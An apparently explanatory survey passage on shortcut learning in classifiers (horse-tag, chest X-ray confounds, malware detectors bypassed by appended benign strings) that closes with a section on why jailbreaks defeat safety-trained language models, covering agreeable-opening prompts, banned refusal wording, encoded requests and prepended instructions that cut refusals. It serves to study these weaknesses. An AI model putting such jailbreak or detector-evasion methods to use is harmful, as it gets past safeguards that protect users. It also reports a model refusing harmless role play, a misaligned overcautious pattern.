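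SpRAy starts with a map for every image. To make one, it takes the model's output score and shares it out backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its share to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed, until every pixel has a part of the total. SpRAy then measures the similarity of each pair of maps, for instance as

similarity = exp(−*d*² ÷ 2*σ*²),

where *d* is the distance between the maps and *σ* sets how fast similarity falls with distance. A clustering algorithm groups similar maps, and a person looks at a few from each group.

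Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to an image classifier that was good at recognising horses. The maps fell into four groups. In one, the classifier responded to a horse and rider, in another to hurdles and other riding equipment, and in the remaining two to a source tag in the corner of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which nobody had noticed even though the collection of 9,963 images was widely used. Editing the images confirmed what the maps suggested, that the classifier was using the tag as a shortcut. Cutting the tag out greatly lowered the classifier's score for "horse", and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

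SpRAy also found a cue that the researchers had missed when they checked the maps by hand. Software had padded the pictures to make them square, and a neural network was recognising aeroplanes partly from this padding, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) extended the method to larger datasets by plotting the maps as points in two dimensions, where unusual groups are easier to see.

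SpRAy works best when a cue is simple and common. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, coloured half the images of the digit 0 red, and the maps fell into two clear groups, one for images that the model recognised by colour and one for images that it recognised by shape. SpRAy worked poorly when the features were more complex or when very few examples broke the link between cue and label. The second weakness is a problem because a model is especially likely to learn a cue that almost always predicts the right label in training.

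### Cues that nobody suspected

The tag on the horse pictures was easy to recognise as a problem once someone saw it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied how well explanations work when testers don't know what to look for. They added a cue for one class to medical scans and dog photographs, then trained models on them. The cue was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had placed in other classes. They kept models that switched to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and compared them with normal models that switched less than 10% of the time.

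When the image contained the tag, the maps usually highlighted it, but they often did so for the normal models too, which did not use it. A tester with no reason to include the cue would often use images without it, and on those images the maps gave little sign that anything was wrong. All the methods did poorly on the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

They also asked 200 people to rate whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who did not know about possible cues gave the defective models a median rating of 3 when shown any of three kinds of explanation and 4 when shown none. The explanations made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. Among people who had been warned, only the group using TCAV rejected the models, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a model responds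 to a concept the tester names in advance.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) replies that some explanations may reveal an unsuspected cue. It evaluates explanations by comparing those from models that use a cue with those from models that do not. But a tester with one suspect model usually has no clean version to compare it with.

### Screening on examples that contradict the cue

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) automated the search for suspect features in text classifiers. They tested it mainly on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They showed a large language model samples of the training pairs without their labels and asked it to propose surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. One pattern might be that the second sentence contains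 "never". Statistical tests then kept the patterns that correlated with a particular label in one part of the data and again in another.

This step finds patterns in the data, but a classifier trained on the data may not use them. For example, the odds that a sentence pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high if it contains "never" as if it does not. A classifier that understood both sentences would also label pairs with "never" as contradictions more often, because more of them are contradictions.

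The screening step therefore looks at pairs that contain the cue but whose correct label is not the one the cue suggests. A classifier that relies on "never" will still often answer "contradiction" for these pairs, while one that understands the sentences will not. Suppose the data contain 200 such pairs and 1,000 control pairs that lack the word and are also not contradictions. The classifier answers "contradiction" for 90 of the 200 (45%) and 150 of the 1,000 (15%).

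To see whether chance could explain the gap, the tester pools the two groups. The classifier gave that answer 240 times in 1,200, a rate of 20%. The test statistic is the gap divided by the size of gap that chance would typically produce at that rate:

*z* = (0.45 − 0.15) ÷ √(0.20 × 0.80 × (1/200 + 1/1,000)) = 0.30 ÷ 0.031 ≈ 9.7.

At the usual 5% level, a value above about 1.64 is evidence that the first rate is higher, so chance is not a plausible explanation here.

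Screening is better evidence than an attribution score because it measures the classifier's answers on real text. It also needs no edited examples, so testers can discard weak candidates with little work. But pairs with "never" may differ from the controls in other ways. They may be longer, or the negation may make them harder to reason about. The classifier would then make more mistakes on them even if it didn't treat "never" as a cue.

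### Removing the cue and nothing else

For each pattern that passed the screen, Ravuru and Srivastava used the language model GPT-4o to rewrite examples so that the pattern disappeared but the correct answer stayed the same. For example, "The pool is open all year" implies "The pool never closes", but a classifier that relies on the word "never" might put the probability of "contradiction" at 70%. If changing the second sentence to "The pool stays open" lowers that probability to 20%, "never" was probably responsible for most of the original 70%.

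The code for each pattern checked that the edit had removed the pattern, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the edit had preserved the meaning. Rejected edits went back for another attempt. A pattern counted as a cause if removing it lowered the average probability of the associated label by more than three percentage points and the drop was statistically significant.

Of the ten MNLI patterns that reached this stage, the test confirmed nine for a classifier called BERT and six for RoBERTa, a similar model with stronger initial training. Three patterns involving contradiction affected BERT but had no clear effect on RoBERTa, although both had trained on the same sentence pairs. The pattern that the test confirmed for neither model combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. This combination raised the odds of a contradiction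 tenfold in the data, so even a strong pattern in the data may have no effect on a model. An attack that exploits one classifier's shortcut may therefore fail on another, and a developer cannot list a model's weaknesses from the training data alone.

In each of two collections of film reviews, the statistical step found ten word patterns associated with positive or negative labels. Only 5 in one collection and 8 in the other appeared often enough to test, and none of these passed the counterfactual test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words such as "wonderful" are part of what makes a review positive. The result is a useful but undemanding check against false alarms, because an edit that keeps a review positive will probably replace one word of praise with another, giving the classifier little reason to change its answer.

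The test also depends on the quality of the edits. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 left the correct label unchanged. The other six changed it, so a good classifier should have changed its answer too, which could be mistaken for reliance on a cue. A few such errors matter little in an average over many edits, but a tester diagnosing a single attack should read the edit to check that the correct label is still the same.

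### Two accurate models that use different features

Removing one feature from a photograph is harder than removing one word from a sentence. In *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026) used an image generator whose internal settings each control an aspect of the picture, such as eyebrow shape or lighting direction. Their tool, Detect, generates a face, changes one setting, and measures how much the classifier's score falls. A model that handles both images and text then compares the two pictures and checks whether the change affected the feature the classifier is supposed to recognise.

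The generator had 9,088 settings. Slightly changing each one to estimate its effect took about 140 seconds, so Detect used an attribution method, SmoothGrad, to choose which ones to change. This took about six seconds and found settings with much larger effects. Attribution works well here because changing the picture afterwards will expose a bad suggestion, though it can still overlook a feature that matters.

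Chen and colleagues tested two models that detect eyeglasses: ResNet50, which was 99.7% accurate, and SWAG, which has a different architecture and was 99.2% accurate. They counted a setting as influential if changing it lowered the score by more than 40%. Of the frequently influential settings, 65% changed the glasses themselves for ResNet50, compared with 41% for SWAG. The irrelevant features that influenced ResNet50 included eyebrow height and clothing, while SWAG responded more to face width and lighting.

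The two models would have looked nearly equal on an accuracy test, but an attacker might do better by altering the lighting against one and the eyebrows against the other. The percentages do not show which model is easier to fool, because they count settings rather than successful attacks, and a 40% fall in the score may leave the answer unchanged.

Chen and colleagues also ran SpRAy on the eyeglasses task. Most of the maps did not form clear groups, and many highlighted the area around the eyes. A tester cannot tell from such a map whether the model is responding to the glasses or to the eyebrows just above them. The tester can find out by changing the eyebrows while keeping the glasses the same.

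### What counterfactual tests can miss

Counterfactual tests measure the model's output, so they avoid the main problem with attribution maps, which can stay the same regardless of what the model has learned. They only partly solve the problem of unsuspected cues, because a person or program must still propose a cue before it can be tested. UNMASK and Detect propose candidates automatically, but UNMASK can only find patterns that fit into a line of code, which excludes most patterns of topic and style. Detect can only find features that its image generator can vary.

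An edit can also change more than the tester intended. Greying out part of a photograph creates a grey patch that the model may never have seen in training. Detect has the same problem, since changing an eyebrow may slightly alter the shading on the glasses. Its settings score 0.75 on a standard measure of how well an image generator separates features, which is better than the 0.54 of a common alternative but not perfect. To check for side effects, testers can remove the same cue in several ways, for example by deleting the footer, replacing it with neutral text and moving it to an attachment. If the verdict changes every time, a side effect of one edit probably isn't the cause.

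Exploited features are harder to identify when they work together. Suppose a spam message with a legal footer and a company address gets past two filters. One filter delivers the message if either feature is present, while the other delivers it only if both are. A blocked message counts as 0 and a delivered one as 1.

| Cues in the message | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
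| Footer only | 1 | 0 |
| Address only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP score of each cue | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Result after removing one cue | 1 | 0 |

SHAP gives the same scores for both filters, whether the attack needs both cues or only one, although the filters need different repairs. If the attack needs both cues, making the filter ignore either one stops it. If either cue is enough, the developer has to deal with both. Removing one cue distinguishes the filters, but when either cue is enough, a tester who only removes them one at a time might conclude that neither matters, so the tester also has to remove both together.

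Ravuru and Srivastava ran into this problem. When an example contained several of their patterns, the edits normally removed them all at once, so one pattern might have caused more of the fall in probability than another. All ten patterns passed this version of the test on a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity. When the edits removed only one pattern at a time, one of the ten no longer passed the test with BERT.

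Ten cues, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations, which is too many to check by hand for every attack. A tester can start by removing all the suspected cues together. If the attack still works, the tester has missed something. If it stops working, the tester can put the cues back one at a time and in pairs to find the smallest set that makes the attack succeed again.

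## Which features do models rely on too much?

The legal footer in the spam filter example, the source tag on the horse photographs and the word "never" in the sentence pairs were all correlated with particular labels in the training data, so training rewarded models for using them. Models rely on such cues instead of the real signal because the cues often predict the training labels better and are often easier to learn.

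### Why a cue beats the real signal

Suppose a cue agrees with the correct label in 95% of training examples and the real signal agrees in 85%. A model that uses only the cue scores 95%, ten points more than a model that uses only the signal. If an attacker then makes the cue disagree with the label 95% of the time, the first model's accuracy falls to 5%, while the second's stays at 85%.

Giving the model both features does not help. If their errors are independent, the cue and the real signal disagree on 0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 18.5% of examples, and the cue is right in 77% of those. The most accurate rule is therefore to always follow the cue and ignore the real signal.

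Neural networks can also rely on a cue that predicts less well than another, because they tend to learn simple patterns first. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested this with 50,000 images that each joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so a network could have used either half. Shuffling the digits among the test images reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling the vehicles left it unchanged. The networks had learned to use only the digit, so anyone who swapped it could change the prediction from "truck" to "car".

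In an artificial dataset, one simple feature could give at most 95% accuracy, and several more complicated ones could each give 100%. The networks still relied only on the simple one. Shah and colleagues measured simplicity by counting how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes as well as a given feature allows. The simple feature needed one piece, and the complicated ones needed four.

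Networks are not always this extreme. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) studied cases where the simple features predicted the label for only some groups of examples, and found that complex features kept some influence. It compared this behavior to a multi-level decision tree, with the network using simple features where they work and other features elsewhere.

The amount of training data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. For *N* examples, a candidate model costs

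bits to describe the model + *N* × extra bits per label,

where the extra bits measure how far its predictions fall short of the best possible ones. Say a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.3 bits per label, and the real signal takes 4,000 bits and wastes 0.1. The shortcut is cheaper up to 3,000 ÷ 0.2 = 15,000 examples, and beyond that the real signal is. But a third model might also work out where each picture came from and adjust its answer accordingly. If that takes 14,000 bits and wastes 0.05 per label, it becomes the cheapest at 200,000 examples. More data first removes a crude shortcut and later pays for an elaborate one.

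Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of digits with a misleading colour and a watermark that depended on the source. The networks switched features in the order the theory predicted. But in the example with the 95% cue, no amount of similar data would make a network switch if the cue is also the simpler feature.

### Texture and fine detail in images

The best-known claim about over-reliance in image classifiers concerns texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed these to people and to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which look for small patterns across an image and combine them. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time,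 while a ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time and otherwise chose the texture.

The training task probably explains much of this. A modified ResNet-50 limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right class among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9% for the normal version. Small patches are enough for most of the task, so a network gains little by learning outlines. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture uninformative. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time, although its architecture had not changed.

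Critics objected that the borrowed texture in the test pictures covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the image. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) started with a white background and gradually restored the textured one, and ResNet-50's preference for texture increased as the background texture returned. In the human experiment, people answered by clicking on icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have biased them towards shape.

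In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) avoided the conflict by weakening one feature at a time, then measured how much of its normal accuracy each model kept. A smoothing filter reduced texture. Cutting the picture into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces destroyed the overall shape, and a 6 × 6 grid also destroyed the shape of smaller parts. Twenty people took the same test.

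| | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| CLIP | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs depend mainly on the shape of small parts, and that better training reduces this dependence. CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with captions, came closest to people. The researchers also found that networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images more on texture.

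The table is inconclusive because the treatments differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only about 18% of the shape. This difference may explain part of the gap between 80% and 28%. Shuffling also creates sharp edges between the pieces, which ordinary photographs do not have.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the original conflict pictures are hard to recognise. Networks choosing from all their classes picked the intended shape in 4% of cases and the intended texture in 21%. A score based only on the ratio between the two doesn't show this, because a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The researchers built 6,000 clearer images, each showing either a shape or a texture,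 and gave a model credit according to how high it ranked the correct class: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/100 for hundredth. Texture made up 0.49 of ResNet-50's total credit on these images, which is close to even, whereas the same model's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old pictures.

The two results measure different things, however. The new images show which cues a model can recognise, but an attacker wants to know which cue it follows when they conflict. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as texture. Geirhos and colleagues called a surface covered with many small bottles a "bottle texture", while Burgert and colleagues would class some of what Geirhos's group called texture as local shape. Under either definition, a ResNet-50 with basic training relies heavily on small details, and scrambling the overall outline reduces its performance only slightly. An attacker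 who controls an object's surface, for instance with a printed wrap, may therefore be able to mislead such a model without changing the object's outline.

### Backgrounds and co-occurring objects

A classifier that sorts birds into water birds and land birds can do well by relying on the background, because photographs of ducks usually contain water, but it will then misclassify a duck on a lawn. Similarly, Shah and colleagues point out that separating swans from bears by looking for white would work for almost everything except polar bears. An attacker can exploit either weakness without editing an image, by photographing the object in an unusual place or choosing an unusual specimen.

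The eyebrows and lighting that influenced the two eyeglasses detectors are cues of the same kind. Chen and colleagues found that the convolutional models they had fully trained for the task tended to rely on traits that appear alongside the target. Their transformers, a newer architecture, were trained on looser labels and responded more to the surroundings. Because the models differed in both architecture and training, the comparison cannot establish which explains the different results.

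Co-occurring objects cause more trouble when they result from the thing the model is meant to detect. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) warn that a network could learn to detect the tube instead. It would then do well on X-rays of treated patients but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

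### Marks on X-rays and words in pictures

Zech and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could tell which of these two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. They scored pneumonia detectors by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5, but a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by hospital scored 0.861.

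A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on a mixture of the two hospitals' X-rays, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone. The network evidently got much of its 0.931 by telling the hospitals apart. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, which it had not seen in training.

To check whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, they varied it across training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the mixture and 0.732 on Indiana's images. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and NIH 0.1%, it scored 0.899 on the mixture and 0.641 on Indiana's. The network relied more on the hospital when the hospital was a better predictor of pneumonia. The fall on Indiana's images is less certain than the rise on the mixture, because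 the Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia.

Radiographers place a small metal marker on the patient to show left and right, and the marker's style differs between hospitals. The network used these markers, but erasing them would not have stopped it from identifying the hospital. When the researchers divided each NIH image into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% confidence. This is probably because differences in equipment and image processing show up across the whole image.

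A more extreme case is the many published COVID-19 detectors that learned from positive X-rays in one collection and negative X-rays in another. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) calls this worst-case confounding, because a model can label the X-rays correctly by telling the collections apart, without learning anything about the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a detector in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 positive images, mostly from scientific publications, and 112,120 negative images from NIH. The detector lost half its performance on X-rays from other sources.

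DeGrave and colleagues then tested individual cues. When they swapped the left-right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, each image's predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted toward the label of the X-ray its new marker came from. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of the image also raised the odds, probably because patients in the two collections were positioned differently. An attacker could therefore shift such a detector's output without altering the lungs in the image, although the researchers reported changes in the odds rather than how often the diagnosis changed.

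Written words can override the object itself. In 2021, researchers at OpenAI stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, and CLIP identified it as an iPod. Captions often repeat the words visible in a picture, so a model that learns from captions has good reason to read them. CLIP resembled people most closely when Burgert's team suppressed shape, texture and colour, but that test did not include writing. (A later section covers repairs for this failure.)

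### File headers and harmless text in malware detectors

MalConv is a neural network that classifies Windows programs from their raw bytes, without a person choosing the features. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, asked what it had learned. They used an attribution method called Integrated Gradients, which compares the input *x* with an empty baseline *x′*, here an empty file:

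attribution of *xᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x′ᵢ*) × average slope of the output with respect to *xᵢ* on the straight path from *x′* to *x*.

The attributions add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the program and for the empty file, so testers can total them for each part of the program. The headers, which mostly tell Windows how to load the program, outweighed the other parts, though the program's code also had a large share. MalConv even gave weight to the DOS header, a leftover from the 1980s in which modern Windows reads only two values.

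The researchers checked this by changing only the unused part of the DOS header, which doesn't affect the program's behaviour. The network then classified 52 of the 60 malware samples as harmless, which shows that bytes irrelevant to what a program does can change the network's classification. The test doesn't show how much the header matters in ordinary files, because the researchers chose the new bytes to change the network's output, using full access to its internal workings.

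In 2019, attackers could fool the antivirus product Cylance without such access because its whitelist led it to trust files that contained certain strings. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution by masking malware* reports that the product missed almost 90% of 384 malicious programs after researchers added text from a video game to them. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the researchers reported a success rate of about 85%, while the company's own tests gave 50%. The company did not dispute the cause, and it changed the product within three days of learning of it.

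The CERT Coordination Center describes the flaw as over-reliance on specific details, a common weakness in machine learning. It is especially easy to exploit in malware detection because an attacker can add harmless material to a program without making the program less harmful. If a detector lowers a program's threat score for features that look harmless, the attacker can add such features to cancel out any evidence against the program.

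### Overlapping words and negation

Models that judge whether one sentence implies another often rely on shared words. In ordinary training data, sentences that follow from each other tend to share words, so a model that counts the overlap will usually be right. But it can be wrong about pairs like "The lawyer thanked the doctor" and "The doctor thanked the lawyer", which contain the same words although neither implies the other. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) notes that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found in 2019 that language models exploit such surface patterns. If a company used such a model to check summaries against their sources, a false claim could get through by reusing the source's words in a different order.

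Negation pushes models toward predicting contradiction, because words such as "never" often appear in training examples labeled as contradictions. If a fact-checking model relies on these words, an attacker could make it reject a true statement by phrasing the statement negatively.

### Sentence patterns in language models

Shaib and colleagues looked for a less obvious cue, the order of the parts of speech in a sentence. "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, verb. If most questions with this pattern in the training data are about geography, a model might learn to treat the pattern itself as a sign of a geography question. When they asked a trained model "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has much the same pattern but no meaning, it still answered "France".

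To study this in a controlled setting, they built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts on Wikipedia, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a book, and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, an open language model, on this set, with 1, 7 and 13 billion weights. Then they tested each fact in five variants of the prompt, once with the pattern for that type of fact and once with a pattern borrowed from another subject area. The table shows the share of correct answers with the matching pattern, then with the borrowed one. The examples in the second column illustrate the variants with the question about Paris.

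| Variant | Example | 1 billion | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | Where is Paris located? | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Random words, same pattern | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
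| Paraphrase, new pattern | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

A borrowed pattern lowered accuracy by 0.41 to 0.54 when it used the exact wording or synonyms, and the largest model did no better than the smallest. The models did as well with antonyms as with synonyms, so the meaning of those words had little effect on their answers. Random words in the same pattern mostly failed to trigger the answers, so the models seem to have needed both the pattern and wording that was at least fluent.

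The experiment's design made the sentence pattern unusually important. The researchers wrote prompts that said only that two things were related, so that no word would reveal the type of fact. A model asked what a city "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" could reasonably name a country, a river or a football club. Only the phrasing indicated which answer was correct in the training set. The experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to treat sentence patterns as a sign of the subject, but weaker evidence that a model would rely on the pattern instead of the words when the words make the question clear.

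The evidence on models already in use is weaker still. Shaib and colleagues took instruction templates from FlanV2, a public collection of training data, and compared templates from the same tasks across several models. When they replaced words with synonyms in a test of classifying tweets as positive or negative, OLMo-2-7B scored 0.85 on its "own" templates and 0.48 on the others. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.69 and 0.36, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.33 on both. Only OLMo is known to have trained on this data, and the researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama speculative.

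The way they sorted the templates is also a problem. They counted a template as a model's own if the model answered correctly when given the template's exact wording, and as foreign if it did not. A template that confused the model for any reason, such as awkward wording, would count as foreign and would probably confuse it again after a few words were swapped for synonyms. Some gap between the two groups would therefore appear even in a model that ignored sentence patterns.

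Sentence patterns may also affect whether a model refuses a request. OLMo-2-7B-Instruct refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests. When the researchers put an instruction from a set of reasoning exercises in front of each request, it refused only 2.5%. Those exercises contained no refusals, so the model may have learned that text of this kind always gets an answer. (How a document's style can make its instructions seem authoritative is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

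However, the same experiment gives reasons to doubt that the pattern was responsible. Replacing the instruction's words with synonyms kept the pattern, but the refusal rate went back up to 35.7%, about the same as for a paraphrase with a different pattern (34.9%). Instructions from a second set, which the researchers labelled "math", raised the refusal rate in eight of ten versions. The added text changed the model's behaviour, but its exact wording seems to have mattered more than its grammar. To find the cause, a developer would have to vary the words and the pattern separately, with many instructions.

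### Which cues would survive better data?

Hospital markers predict disease only because of how the images were assembled. In a fair sample of patients, the style of a metal marker would be almost unrelated to COVID-19. Janizek told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that changing the architecture had a limited effect, but collecting better data had a very sizeable effect. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study supply both positive and negative cases.

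Removing suspicious marks one at a time works less well. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia after removing large age differences, traces of low-resolution files and differences in positioning, but the networks still learned cues specific to each source. Drawing the images from one region does not reliably solve the problem either. When DeGrave and colleagues took both groups of images from the area around Valencia, Spain, performance again fell on outside images.

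The link between sentence patterns and subjects is probably also largely accidental, at least where developers produce thousands of training examples from a few templates. Shaib and colleagues recommend using many patterns within each subject, which would weaken the link. Negation is a mixed case, because writers who must invent a contradiction may use "never" more often than other people do, but real contradictions contain negations too.

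Backgrounds, textures and overlapping words would still predict the label in a larger and fairer sample, because ducks do swim on water and elephants do have wrinkled skin. To break the link, developers have to find or create unusual examples, like the repainted photographs. The link between chest tubes and the diagnosis would also persist, since hospitals everywhere use the tubes, so testing the model at a new hospital would not expose the problem. In that case, developers would do better to change the task, for example by training and testing only on X-rays taken before treatment.

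Malware headers and strings differ from the examples above because the attacker writes the file. Better data might stop a detector from relying on a useless header. But a feature that an attacker can easily change is a poor basis for a verdict, even if it separates today's malware from harmless programs very well. The CERT Coordination Center expected that the features left in Cylance's product after the repair would "almost certainly" give attackers enough room to try again.

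## Why do jailbreaks succeed against safety-trained language models?

A jailbreak leaves a harmful request in place and changes the text around it, much as malware authors pad a program with harmless material. The model still has the knowledge to answer. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2026) cites earlier evidence that one common safety-training method teaches a model to avoid toxic text without removing its ability to write it. To explain a jailbreak, testers therefore have to find out why the model didn't refuse. Researchers first looked for the cause in how developers train models to refuse, and later in the model's internal state as it reads the prompt.

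### How developers train a model to refuse

Once a language model can predict text, developers fine-tune it on example conversations. People or another AI model then compare pairs of its answers, and a separate model is trained to predict which answer they would prefer. That prediction is used as a reward. The reward is highest for helpful answers to ordinary requests and for refusals of requests the developer wants to block.

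Training does not pursue the reward alone. In the method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, it maximises roughly

reward − *β* × (distance from the earlier model) + *γ* × (how well the model still predicts ordinary text),

where *β* and *γ* set how much the last two terms count. These terms keep the model fluent, but they can also work against a refusal that would be a very unnatural continuation of the text so far.

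*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two explanations for jailbreaks. The first is competing objectives, where a prompt can set the model's training to follow instructions and continue text naturally against its training to refuse. For example, the prompt might ask the model to open with a cheerful agreement. The model follows this instruction because it is harmless in itself, and text that opens with agreement rarely goes on to refuse. The second is mismatched generalization, which arises because a model learns its abilities from a vast range of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower set of examples. It may understand a request in a form those examples never covered, such as a text encoding, without having learned to refuse it.

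They tested both ideas on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, among the strongest models of the time. They used 32 harmful requests from the two companies' red teaming and changed one part of a prompt at a time. The table shows how often the model gave the harmful answer.

| Type of prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Asks for an agreeable opening | 22% | 0% |
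| Asks for a neutral greeting instead | 6% | 0% |
| Forbids the usual wording of refusals | 25% | 16% |
| Reverses those rules | 0% | 0% |
| Encodes both request and answer | 34% | 38% |
| Encodes the request only | 9% | 0% |
| Encodes the answer only | 6% | 3% |

The rules about wording give the clearest result. On GPT-4, eight of the 32 requests succeeded with the rules and none with the rules reversed, so the prompt's added length alone does not explain the successes. The agreeable opening worked on seven requests and the neutral greeting on two, a difference that could be due to chance.

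The encoding result is more interesting when set beside an older model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear responses to 91% of the encoded requests and harmful answers to only 3%, apparently because it couldn't read the encoding. GPT-4 could read it, and was more vulnerable as a result. Wei and colleagues conclude that larger models will not solve the problem by themselves, since each new ability is something else that safety training has to cover. (A weaker model used as a filter would have the same blind spot; a later section covers classifiers that guard models.)

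Developers trained Claude v1.3 against role-play jailbreaks, and every such jailbreak failed, but the model also refused a harmless request that used the same role play. It had probably learned to treat role play itself as a reason to refuse, an over-reliance on a cue that leads to needless refusals instead of harmful answers. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the other attacks still worked.

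All these tests changed only the prompt. Wei and colleagues could not retrain the companies' models or look inside them, and they call their confirmation indirect. To show that competing objectives are a root cause, someone would have to train a second model without the competing objectives and repeat the attacks on it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) looks for further evidence of mismatched generalization in attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

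### Reading and changing a model's internal state

Researchers can observe what an open model computes between receiving a prompt and producing an answer. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At every layer, it represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand long, called the token's internal state or activation. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with one dimension for each number, and a concept often corresponds to a direction in that space.

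A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept off the internal state. To build one for harmfulness, researchers record the states that harmful and harmless requests produce and fit a formula such as

score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *h* is the state, *w* a list of weights and *b* a constant. If the score sorts new requests correctly, the state contains information about harmfulness. The model may still make no use of that information, so a probe cannot show by itself why a model refused.

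A probe also needs someone to name the concept beforehand. A sparse autoencoder finds candidate concepts without labels. It is a small network that translates a state *h* into a long list of features *f*, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the state from the list:

*f* = *φ*(*W*ₑ*h* + *b*ₑ), *ĥ* = *W*_d *f* + *b*_d.

Training adjusts the *W*s and *b*s to keep *ĥ* close to *h* with as few active features as possible, and the function *φ* can set weak features to zero. This helps separate the overlapping features that superposition creates. Each feature has its own direction in the space, and a person guesses its meaning by reading the texts that activate it most, such as requests to write computer code.

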